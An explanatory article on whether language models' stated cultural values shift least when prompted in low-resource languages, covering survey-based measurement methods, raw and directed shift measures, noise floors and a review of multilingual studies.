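# Why low-resource languages may produce the smallest cultural value shifts in language models

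## What a value shift is and how its size is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants built on these models accept questions in dozens of languages, and people ask them about family, religion and morals. A model's *stated values* are the values it expresses when it answers a question about values or gives advice; the term does not imply that a program holds values as a person does. Stated values often depend on the *prompt language*, which is the language of the question. A *value shift* is the change in a model's stated values, measured from its English answers, when only the prompt language changes.

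According to one hypothesis, value shifts are smallest in *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text. If this is right, a model asked a question in Javanese would give roughly the same answer as in English, but a noticeably different answer in Japanese. Researchers disagree about whether the pattern exists, and some have found larger differences in low-resource languages. Part of the difficulty is that "smallest" has no clear meaning until we specify how to measure the size of a shift.

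### How researchers put value questions to a model

Most measurements start from questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. In the World Values Survey (WVS), an international project that began in 1981, interviewers question samples of the population in many countries about religion, politics, family and morals. The questionnaire for the latest completed round, which ran from 2017 to 2022, has 294 questions, mostly yes-or-no choices and rating scales of four to ten points. The project publishes results by country, which gives researchers human answers to compare with a language model's. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B and compared their answers with those of people in thirteen countries.

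The other common instrument is the Values Survey Module (VSM), which grew out of Geert Hofstede's analysis of survey data from employees of a large international company. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) used the 2013 version, which has 24 questions on values with five options each. For each of six dimensions, such as individualism or uncertainty avoidance, a formula combines the answers to four questions into a score. Each formula also includes a constant that Hofstede's published country scores do not report, so a model's absolute score cannot be compared with a country's. The difference between two scores is unaffected if both use the same constant, because subtraction cancels it.

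To turn a survey question into a prompt, a researcher adds the answer scale and an instruction about the form of the reply. The following prompt is a lightly reworded version of one that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, built from the VSM:

> How important is moderation, in the sense of having few desires? Give a number from 1 to 5, where 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance". Write only "my answer is" and the number, with no explanation.

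The original also had a line asking the model to reply as an American person. This is a *country label*, a statement in the prompt that names the country or culture concerned, and the researcher must leave it out of any test meant to change only the language. The researcher then translates the prompt, submits each version many times in separate conversations, and averages the numbers the model gives.

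Each of these steps can go wrong. Translation can change a question's meaning. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the WVS question about casual sex is narrower in other languages than in English. The German version asks about frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A model might well answer these differently even if its stated values were identical in all three languages. Human respondents in Germany and Egypt also answered the narrower questions, so the human means have the same defect. A model can also answer either as a person or as a program. When the two researchers asked how important leisure time is, without further instruction, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose the opposite end of the scale, adding that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure.

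Researchers must also decide how to score replies they can't interpret. Zhong and colleagues recorded the middle option for these. This creates *default answers*, which don't depend on what the question says. Mixing default and genuine answers can shrink or enlarge a shift for reasons unrelated to values.

Some researchers use scenarios instead of questionnaires. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) note in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that survey-style questions often draw neutral or cautious replies, and they recast WVS questions as dilemmas in which somebody must act. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models, in more than thirty languages, for advice in situations based on Hofstede's dimensions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios with two defensible courses of action and counted how often a model chose each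 in English and in Russian.

A result from one format may not hold in another. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, STONIC, in which the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text completions of everyday situations was only about 0.04. A small shift in survey answers is therefore weak evidence of a small shift in the advice a model gives.

### Pretraining and alignment training

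Developers train a model in two main stages, and either could affect the values expressed in its answers. During *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next fragment. Opinions and assumptions that recur in the text influence those predictions. English dominates the text, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models absorb the political orientations and social norms of English-language web pages along with the language.

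*Alignment training* comes after pretraining and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Typically, people write sample conversations and rate competing answers, and the developer trains the model towards the higher-rated answers so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and treats contested subjects with care. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* also cites evidence that this stage, more than the pretraining text alone, determines the worldview a model expresses. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, however, conclude from the literature that it is still unclear whether the American leaning of many models comes from the text or from later adjustment by American companies.

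Training may differ between languages at either stage. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) observe in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that a model may receive different amounts and kinds of conversation in different languages during alignment training. They could not test this because the developer of the model they studied has not released its training data.

### Resource level

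A language's *resource level* is the amount of digital text that exists in it. Researchers who lack access to a model's training data usually estimate this from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies a large sample of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl uses a program to detect the primary language of each page, and publishes the percentage of pages in each language. The program recognises 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so the great majority have no measured share.

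Yoo and colleagues use a common scheme that classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl pages. High-resource languages, such as German, Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Indonesian, have more than 1%. Medium-resource languages, such as Arabic, Persian, Korean, Hindi and Bengali, have between 0.1% and 1%. Low-resource languages, such as Tamil, Urdu, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili, have less than 0.1%.

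A language's share of Common Crawl is only a proxy for how much of that language a model was trained on. Common Crawl acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English, and developers filter it and add other material. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese laboratory, was trained on a higher proportion of Chinese text than Common Crawl contains.

In an older scheme, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data each had. Labelled data is text that people have annotated for training or testing software. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, they measured plain text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting entries in two research catalogues.

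| Class | Data available | Example languages | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no digital text | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
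| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish, German, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The two schemes agree at the extremes but differ in between. Indonesian is high-resource by its share of the web but is in class 3 because researchers have annotated so little of it. Labels can also change easily for languages near a boundary. Yoo and colleagues put Bengali in the medium tier in their list of 31 languages, but it is low-resource in the set of nine they took from earlier work. Two studies with conflicting findings on "low-resource languages" may therefore be about different languages.

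A language's resource level is also different from its number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues open with two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and about 5,500 articles. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a survey of language models in non-English content analysis, puts Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian in its medium-resource group although each has hundreds of millions of speakers.

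Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, divide a language's share of online content by its share of the world's speakers. English scores 10.59 and Persian 1.46. Mandarin, with 941 million speakers and 1.2% of online content, scores 0.10, exactly the cutoff they set between high and low. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, sort languages by number of users and by vitality, a measure of how securely a community is passing its language on. The hypothesis about small value shifts concerns the amount of text in a language, which neither number of users nor vitality measures.

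### Raw shift and directed shift

Let *m* stand for the model's mean answer to a question over repeated runs, and *h* for the mean answer of the people whom the survey's interviewers questioned. The simplest measure of a value shift is its size, whatever its direction:

raw shift = |*m*_local − *m*_English|

A second measure compares the model's change with the difference between the two human populations:

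directed shift = (*m*_local − *m*_English) / (*h*_local − *h*_English)

A directed shift of 1 means the model's answer changes by as much as the human answer does, and in the same direction. Zero means no change, a negative number means a change in the opposite direction, and a number above 1 means the model's answer changes in the same direction but by more than the human answer does.

Suppose a model answers 8 in English to a question with a 10-point scale, and the human mean is 7 in the United States and 3 in the country where people speak the local language. If the model answers 6 in the local language, the raw shift is |6 − 8| = 2, and the directed shift is (6 − 8)/(3 − 7) = −2/−4 = 0.5. The model has moved toward the local population by half the difference between the two human means. If it answers 9 instead, the raw shift is only 1, and the directed shift is (9 − 8)/(3 − 7) = −0.25,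 because the model has moved away from the local population by a quarter of that difference. The raw shift alone would make the second change look like a smaller version of the first, although it goes in the opposite direction.

The formula takes its direction from the two human means and does not account for where the model started. With the same human means, a model that answered 2 in English and 1 in the local language would have a directed shift of 0.25, even though its answer moved from one point below the local mean to two points below it. When the English answer is already beyond the local mean, the distance |*m*_local − *h*_local| should be reported alongside the directed shift.

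The directed shift also depends on which human population is paired with the language, because each pairing gives a different denominator for the same model answers. English is spoken in Britain and Kenya as well as the United States, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* pairs Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. A mean can also hide a divided public, since if half of a country's people choose 1 and half choose 9, the mean is 5, which neither group chose.

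The more serious weakness appears when the two human means are nearly equal. Suppose the local mean is 6.9, the American mean is 7, and the model's answer moves from 8 to 7.8. The directed shift is −0.2/−0.1 = 2, so a trivial change looks like an overshoot. If the survey had reached slightly different people and found a local mean of 7.1, the same model answers would give −2. An error of 0.2 in the model's mean changes the directed shift by 0.05 when the human means differ by 4 points, but by 2 when they differ by 0.1. If the human means are equal, the directed shift is undefined.

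Researchers can discard questions on which the two populations barely differ, or they can pool the questions before dividing. One way to pool is to multiply the model's change by the human difference on each question, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared human differences. This gives more weight to questions with large human differences. The two cases already worked out had directed shifts of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. The pooled figure is (8 + 0.02)/(16 + 0.01), or about 0.50, close to the shift on the only informative question of the two.

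### The noise floor

Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same English prompt may yield a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning can also change the answer. The *noise floor* is the difference that sampling or rewording produces between two sets of answers in the same language, and it makes up part of any raw shift.

Kumar's *Lost in Translation* (2026), which deals with stereotype scores and shares only its main title with the 2023 survey, explains why a raw shift needs this yardstick. A raw shift is an absolute value, so random variation puts it above zero even when nothing has changed. If a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of half a point, the means of two batches of twelve English runs will differ by about 0.16 on average. If the second batch were labelled "Swahili", that difference would count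 as a raw shift.

Repeating the same prompt measures only the variation from random sampling, which tends to be modest. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran each prompt twelve times, and 87% of replies matched the most common reply to that prompt. The figure was 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 76% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Changes of layout can distort the measurement more. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options in English and measured how far the answers moved, on a scale where a value above 1 means a gap larger than the typical one between human populations of different nations. Their six models ranged from 0.23 to 1.03, so the answers of the highest, Qwen-14B, moved about as far as the typical gap between nations. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier, but that would need to be checked. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier instruments for measuring model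 values, and only three came with any statistic on reliability.

Kumar tested ten open models on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one against it, to see which sentence each model rated as more likely. To account for the effect of wording, Kumar also translated every English test item into German, Finnish and Japanese and back, had a language model rewrite 100 of the same items, and scored the reworded English as if it were a foreign language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the original and reworded English was 0.008. The gap between English and Spanish was 0.007, no larger than the gap from rewording alone, and the gap between English and Hindi was 0.030.

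This floor depends mostly on the number of questions and is higher for shorter questionnaires. If no real shift exists and the changes on single items have standard deviation σ, the average over *n* items lies about σ√(2/(π*n*)) from zero. On a 10-point survey scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the floor is 0.19 points for 39 questions and 0.38 for ten.

A floor helps in judging how large a shift is but does not show whether it is real, so Kumar uses a permutation test. If language made no difference, the change on each item would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average is as large as the observed one.

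Kumar also planted artificial shifts in the data to test whether the procedure would detect them. With about 360 items, it detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. A study that finds no shift in a low-resource language such as Javanese may therefore have had too few questions to detect one.

Rewording only the English may also be too lenient a standard, because a model may answer less consistently in the other language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave a political questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, and paraphrased it in all three. To check the effect of translation, they also made independent machine translations into Spanish and French. Differences between the languages persisted across the paraphrases and translations, but the size of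 particular shifts, and in some cases their sign, changed with the wording.

### Which language has the smallest shift

The measures can rank different languages last. In the following invented example, the model answers 8 in English and the American mean is 7.

| Language | Local human mean | Model's answer | Raw shift | Directed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 1 | −0.25 |
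| C | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

Language C has the smallest raw shift but the largest directed shift. Language B has the smallest directed shift, whether "smallest" means the lowest number or the one nearest to zero. If the noise floor is 0.3, the result for C is not evidence of a shift in either direction. If C is low-resource and A is not, the same data will support the hypothesis when measured by raw shift and contradict it when measured by directed shift. The model's small raw shift for C might even be correct, since people in that country answer almost as Americans do.

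Averaging over questions can also reverse a ranking. If a model's answers rise by 2 on one question and fall by 2 on another, its average change is zero when the signs are kept, but its average raw shift is 2 when they are ignored. Kumar's Spanish results show something similar. The average hardly moved, and its shift was the smallest of the seven languages, but the individual answers followed a different pattern from the English ones. An item's English score predicted its Spanish score much less well than it predicted the score of a reworded English version (a slope of 0.37 against 0.66).

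### Four explanations for a small shift

A small value shift in a low-resource language has four competing explanations. The model may have had too little training text in the language to associate its words with any values other than those learned from English. The model's comprehension may be so weak that it gives default answers, such as the midpoint of the scale, the first option or a refusal. It may rely on an *English pivot*, handling non-English prompts through representations or reasoning tied to English. Or the web text in the language may carry little *cultural signal*, meaning content from which a model could learn the speakers' values.

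## Whether value shifts really shrink as language resources fall

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would ask a model the same value questions in languages of every resource level, measure how far the answers in each language shift from the English ones, allow for the noise floor, and check whether the shifts get smaller as the amount of text falls. No published study appears to have done this across the full range of languages. Researchers who covered many languages mostly measured how well a model's answers agree with human data, while those who measured the size of the shift mostly worked with languages that have plenty of text. The available evidence therefore comes from studies with other purposes.

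### Agreement with human values in 36 languages

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) chose 36 languages that they could each tie to one country. They left out Spanish and Arabic because more than a dozen countries share each of them. Twelve languages were high-resource, twelve medium and twelve low. They used the same percentage cutoffs as Yoo and colleagues, but some languages fall into different groups. For example, Hindi is low-resource in this paper and Persian is high-resource.

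The prompts were requests for advice on 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, and each ended with an instruction to choose a side. In one dilemma, a person with vulnerable relatives can take a medicine that protects the family but makes the person ill every time. Advice to take it counts as collectivist, and advice to refuse it as individualist. Kharchenko and colleagues translated the dilemmas by machine and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemma. They then had each model help classify its own replies, so a model that misread a reply in Sinhala could have misclassified it.

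For each dimension, they correlated the countries' published scores with the percentage of replies on one side. The correlation shows direction, because it is positive only if the advice becomes more individualist as the countries do. But it doesn't measure a directed shift, because it ignores the size of the change. Suppose a model gave individualist advice 50% of the time in the language of the most collectivist country and 53% in that of the most individualist, and the percentages in between rose in proportion to the countries' scores. The correlation would be 1, even though the advice differed by at most 3 percentage points.

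The researchers found the match they were looking for only with GPT-4o on individualism in the high-resource languages, where its advice correlated with the country scores at 0.71 (p < 0.05). Across all 36 languages, 16 of the 25 correlations for translated prompts were negative. The only two above 0.06 were on individualism, at 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for GPT-4o.

The 0.71 correlation may not mean that models pick up the speakers' values only where text is plentiful. Five models, five dimensions and three groups of languages make 75 correlations for the translated prompts alone. About four of those would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no model's advice followed the country scores at all.

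The other reason is that the low-resource countries resemble one another. Eleven of the twelve have individualism scores between 15 and 48, and the exception is Iceland at 83. The high-resource countries run from 5 (Indonesia) to 100 (the Netherlands). A narrow spread lowers a correlation even when a model is just as responsive:

r = *bs* / √(*b*²*s*² + σ²)

Here *b* is the change in the advice for each point of country score, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and σ is the noise. The standard deviation is 25.0 in the high-resource group and 18.5 in the low-resource group. If *b* and σ were the same in both, a correlation of 0.71 in the high-resource group would fall to about 0.60 in the low-resource group, or about 0.36 without Iceland. With twelve countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. A model equally responsive in both groups could therefore easily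 show a significant correlation in only one of them.

The low-resource languages did not do consistently worse either. On uncertainty avoidance, GPT-4's correlations were −0.656 in the high-resource languages, 0.314 in the medium ones and −0.527 in the low ones. Kharchenko and colleagues say the low-resource languages did better than the high-resource ones here. But the advice correlated negatively with the country scores in both groups, and with so few countries the gap between −0.656 and −0.527 could easily be chance. Overall, they conclude that no resource group has a consistent advantage.

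Two further results show how the size of a shift can mislead. In every language, more than 80% of the advice favoured long-term over short-term orientation, even in the languages of Sri Lanka, Georgia and Mongolia, where the country scores favour short-term orientation. Answers near one end of a scale have little room to move in any language, so the results from those three countries are weak evidence that low-resource languages shift a model's answers less. In Japanese, all five models gave mainly collectivist advice, although Japan's individualism score is 62 and that of the United States is 60. This shift is large even though Japanese is a high-resource language, and the human data do not explain it.

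### Other moral tests from 2024

At about the same time, several other groups tested models in many languages, though developers have since replaced those models. Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) built UniVaR, a numerical representation of the values expressed in a model's answers, and applied it in 25 languages. Distances in this representation are raw. Jin and colleagues tested models in over 100 languages with trolley problems, in which someone must decide who will die in an unavoidable accident. They measured accuracy by comparing the models' choices with people's.

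A model can have the same value shift whether its accuracy is high or low. If it answers 5 in both English and the local language, its value shift is zero. Its accuracy is perfect if the local mean is also 5, but poor if the local mean is 9. Accuracy studies are therefore limited evidence on whether value shifts shrink as language resources fall. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* is one such study, relating a model's accuracy to the amount of text online.

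Agarwal and colleagues (2024) reported that moral biases were strongest in lower-resource languages, which is closer to the opposite of the hypothesis. If a model's moral judgments are more skewed in Swahili than in English, the raw shift in Swahili is large, whatever Swahili speakers themselves would judge.

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The models answered it in Arabic, Persian, English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, French and Russian. An earlier project had already collected people's answers in the same languages, so the design would allow a proper measure of directed shift. Aksoy found considerable variation between languages, and some models adapted better than others. None of the eight languages is close to being low-resource.

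### Claude's conversations in 20 languages

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude's values across models and languages* in July 2026. The study used a sample of 309,815 anonymised real conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

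The researchers started with 3,307 value terms that Anthropic had collected in earlier work and grouped them by hand into 339 broader values. A Claude model then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the researchers used a statistical technique to find sets of values that tend to appear together. This produced four axes, each running between two contrasting sets of values. The researchers also identified the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end.

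| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude tended to be polite and playful and to affirm the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

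These are raw differences, because no survey has measured how much warmth Hindi speakers want from an assistant relative to rigour, and a directed shift can't be calculated without that human mean. They also differ from the value shifts defined earlier in two ways. First, the conversations were not the same in each language, and statistical controls for task and topic only approximate a test in which the language alone changes. Second, each position on an axis is measured from the average of all conversations, not from English. English is at the end of three of the four axes, so a language close to the average can still be some way from English.

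The results are some evidence against the idea that raw shifts are small in lower-resource languages. Arabic is at the opposite end from English on three axes, and Hindi on one. Both have less text online than Russian, which is close to English on rigour. But this compares only a few extremes, and the languages at the ends of the fourth axis, Dutch and Indonesian, are both high-resource. The top 20 languages on a commercial platform are also unlikely to include many that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, so the study has little bearing on Javanese or Burmese.

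Sampling error is a lesser concern. With about 15,500 conversations in each language, the standard error of a language's average position is around 0.008 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.03 between two languages is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, the largest lean Anthropic reports for any of the three models is 0.24 standard deviations (Opus 4.7, towards caution), and the company describes the differences between models as small relative to those between conversations.

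The larger problems are the limited coverage of the axes and possible bias in the labels. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the statistical controls. Languages might be ordered quite differently in the other 85%. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models under study. If Sonnet labels an ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth, part of the difference between Hindi and English comes from the labelling. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias between languages.

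Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but one of its suggestions is that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. If so, Claude's values should drift further from the intended ones as data becomes scarcer. Where training has kept Claude's English answers in line with the intended values, raw shifts would then be largest in low-resource languages, contrary to the hypothesis.

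### English and Swahili

Swahili makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, against 42.6% for English, so it falls well within the range the hypothesis covers. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) wrote 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups, such as "A refugee tends to...", and machine-translated them into Swahili. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed each sentence in both languages, with randomness set to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each completion contained a stereotype, whether its tone was positive, negative or neutral, and whether the English and Swahili versions meant the same. The experiment measured social bias rather than answers to a values survey, and the differences it reports are raw.

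The overall rate of stereotypes barely changed between English and Swahili, from 43.4% to 44.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 37.9% to 38.0% for Gemini. Yet the English and Swahili completions had similar meanings in only 44.6% of pairs for GPT-5.2 and 43.4% for Gemini. One of Gemini's pairs was about what people would think of a successful woman. The English completion was that she was bossy or difficult, and the Swahili one was that perhaps she had been lucky or had help. Both are negative stereotypes, so the difference doesn't affect the count of stereotypes or the count of negative completions.

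The figure for similar meanings can't count as a language effect without a baseline for noise. "A refugee tends to..." has many reasonable endings, and without comparing results from English prompts and reworded English prompts, there is no way to tell how many of the dissimilar pairs reflect wording alone.

The change in tone is harder to dismiss. Among Gemini's stereotyped completions, 19.8% were neutral in English and 40.1% in Swahili, while the positive share fell from 28.1% to 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker competence in Swahili makes the model write more blandly. This blandness could make a raw shift look small or large, depending on whether the English answers were already near the middle.

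Refusals, rather than a shift in the model's attitude to race, could explain much of the one change in stereotype rates that clearly stood out. On race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. But GPT-5.2 also refused 169 prompts in English, 104 of them on race and ethnicity, and none in Swahili. The reported effect size implies about 600 prompts on that subject in each language. If the refusals counted as completions without a stereotype, the English rate among prompts that GPT-5.2 completed was about 235 out of 496, or 47%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to about four.

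Zhang and colleagues also tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results are relevant to Anthropic's labels. The model classified English social media posts and Swahili translations of them. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili at detecting whether a post described a source of stress, and from 96.4% to 92.4% at detecting whether it concerned COVID-19. Some of the loss may come from poor translations. The researchers argue that a less sensitive judge would lead them to underestimate differences between languages. But it could also create a difference where none exists. If 43% of completions contained a stereotype in both languages and the judge missed one in twelve of those in Swahili, the measured rate in Swahili would be about 39%.

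With a single low-resource language, the experiment cannot show whether shifts grow or shrink with the amount of text.

### Eight European languages

The hypothesis also requires that shifts in well-resourced languages be real, since otherwise low-resource shifts could not be smaller. The most careful evidence comes from *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026), which avoids machine translation by taking questions from the European Values Study, a survey with human-translated questionnaires that interviewers have used in the field. The paper covers Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

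The researchers first tested more than thirty open models on ten questions and kept the seven that answered most consistently, all from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These seven then answered 24 questions with five-point scales. The researchers used 5,760 prompts for each question, combining all 120 orders of the five options with three prompt endings, two kinds of option symbol and eight languages.

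To separate language from the other variations, they calculated the *mutual information* between the language and the answer:

*I*(*R*; *L*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *L*)

*H*(*R*) is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 2.32 bits if it chooses all five options equally often. *H*(*R* | *L*) is the unpredictability that remains once the language is known. The difference between the two is a raw measure that is zero if answers are distributed the same way in every language.

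Language made a difference in all seven models. On average, knowing the language removed between 0.187 bits (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.353 bits (Qwen2.5 7B) of unpredictability, or roughly 11% to 20% of the total. The order of the options had a similar effect, between 0.209 and 0.261 bits, and language had the larger raw figure in only three models. But a variable with more settings tends to look more informative, and there were 120 orders and only eight languages. Once Labat and colleagues adjusted for this, language mattered more than order in every model. A researcher who uses one fixed order of options, as is common, could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of language.

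The effect also depended heavily on the question. In every language, nearly all the models rejected discrimination against women in hiring, accepted same-sex couples as parents, and supported spending tax money to prevent pollution. The same models' answers to questions about work and family varied with the language. The largest effect was on whether people need a job to develop their talents, and answers also varied on the duties to care for sick parents and to have children. Labat and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have fixed the answers on some subjects and left others alone. A questionnaire about gender equality would then show small shifts in every language, and one about family duties would show larger ones. Comparing two studies can reveal a trend across resource levels only if both use the same questions.

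None of the eight languages is low-resource, and the mutual information is a single figure for all eight, so it can't be used to rank them. *LLMs and Cultural Values* is similarly limited because it covers ten models but only eleven languages. Yoo and colleagues compared 31 languages, including low-resource ones, but they measured activity inside a model rather than its stated values.

### Which version of the pattern has support

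| Study | Languages | Low-resource languages | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharchenko and colleagues | 36 | 12 | Direction, but not size |
| Aksoy | 8 | None | Agreement with human answers |
| Anthropic | 20 | Few, if any | Raw differences from the average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Raw differences in social bias |
| Labat and colleagues | 8 | None | Raw effect of language |

There is no good evidence that raw shifts are smallest in low-resource languages, and the existing evidence points weakly the other way. Agarwal and colleagues found stronger biases in lower-resource languages, Claude's values in Arabic and Hindi are far from its values in English, and Kumar's stereotype scores for Hindi differed more from the English scores than those for Spanish did. These findings don't establish that raw shifts grow as text becomes scarcer, because each comparison covers only a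 few languages, most of which are not very low-resource.

The claim about directed shifts has slightly more support. In the low-resource languages, none of the five models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested gave advice that closely followed the country scores. But the same was true of nearly every test in the high-resource languages. Models seem to commonly fail to follow the speakers' values at all resource levels, and only one correlation out of 75 suggests that this gets worse when a language has less text.

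There is still reason to expect smaller directed shifts in low-resource languages, even if models change their answers by the same amount in every language, because the local scores may be further from the American score. On individualism, the average distance is 32 points for the twelve low-resource countries in the list and 21 points for the eleven high-resource countries other than the United States. If a model's answers, on the same scale, moved 10 points towards the local score in every language, the directed shift for a country at the average distance would be 10/21, or 0.48, in the high-resource group and 10/32, or 0.31, in the low-resource group.

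A regression of shift size on resource level should therefore also include the distance between the two human populations. Otherwise, an effect of cultural distance might look like an effect of scarce text. Thirty-six languages, not an unusual number, would be enough for a correlation of about 0.33 between resource level and shift size to be significant. Suitable model answers may already exist, since Labat and colleagues mention a 2025 project in which Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin gave models a machine-translated political questionnaire in 50 languages.

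## Too little training text in the language

A value shift may be small because the model has had too little text in the language to learn anything that would change its English answer. The argument has three premises:

1. During pretraining, a model learns from text which attitudes usually go with which subjects.
2. The model uses the same parameters (the internal numbers that pretraining adjusts) for every language, so associations from English text can affect its answers in other languages.
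3. Where a language supplies little text, the associations from English outweigh any that the language's own text would teach.

If all three hold, the model's answers in such a language should stay close to its English ones. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, also expect that the less pretraining data a language has, the less likely the model is to behave differently in it than in English. They did not test this, because all five of their languages are high-resource.

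A simple formula shows what the argument predicts. Suppose that the text in a language would, if there were enough of it, move the model's answer *d* points from the English answer. Let *n* be the amount of that text, and let *k* be the amount at which it would have the same weight as the carry-over from English:

value shift = *d* × *n* / (*n* + *k*)

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows *k* for any real model, but it shows that the predicted shift does not decline steadily. If *d* is 4 points, a language with 1% of *k* has a shift of about 0.04, and one with 0.1% has a shift of about 0.004. Both are far below any realistic noise floor, so a survey would find no difference between them, although one language has ten times as much text. Under the formula, a language with little text can also have a larger shift than one with more text if its *d* is large enough.

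### How much text models have in each language

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, compared 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, and found that the amount of crawled web text varied by four orders of magnitude. Few of these languages are among the world's poorest in text, but *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* includes several that are. English accounts for 49.7% of websites, Hindi for 0.04%, Burmese for 0.0025% and Amharic for 0.0006%. Hausa, with 54 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0001%, or one website in a million.

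These figures are rough. Swahili accounts for 0.0015% of websites by this count but about 0.01% of the pages in Common Crawl, nearly seven times the share.

Models probably get an even smaller proportion of non-English text than the web contains. Most developers don't publish the languages of their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them from what the models produce. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and used a program to detect the language of each one. The proportions, in per cent, served as an estimate of the training data:

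| | English | Russian | Japanese | Chinese | All languages outside Common Crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 |

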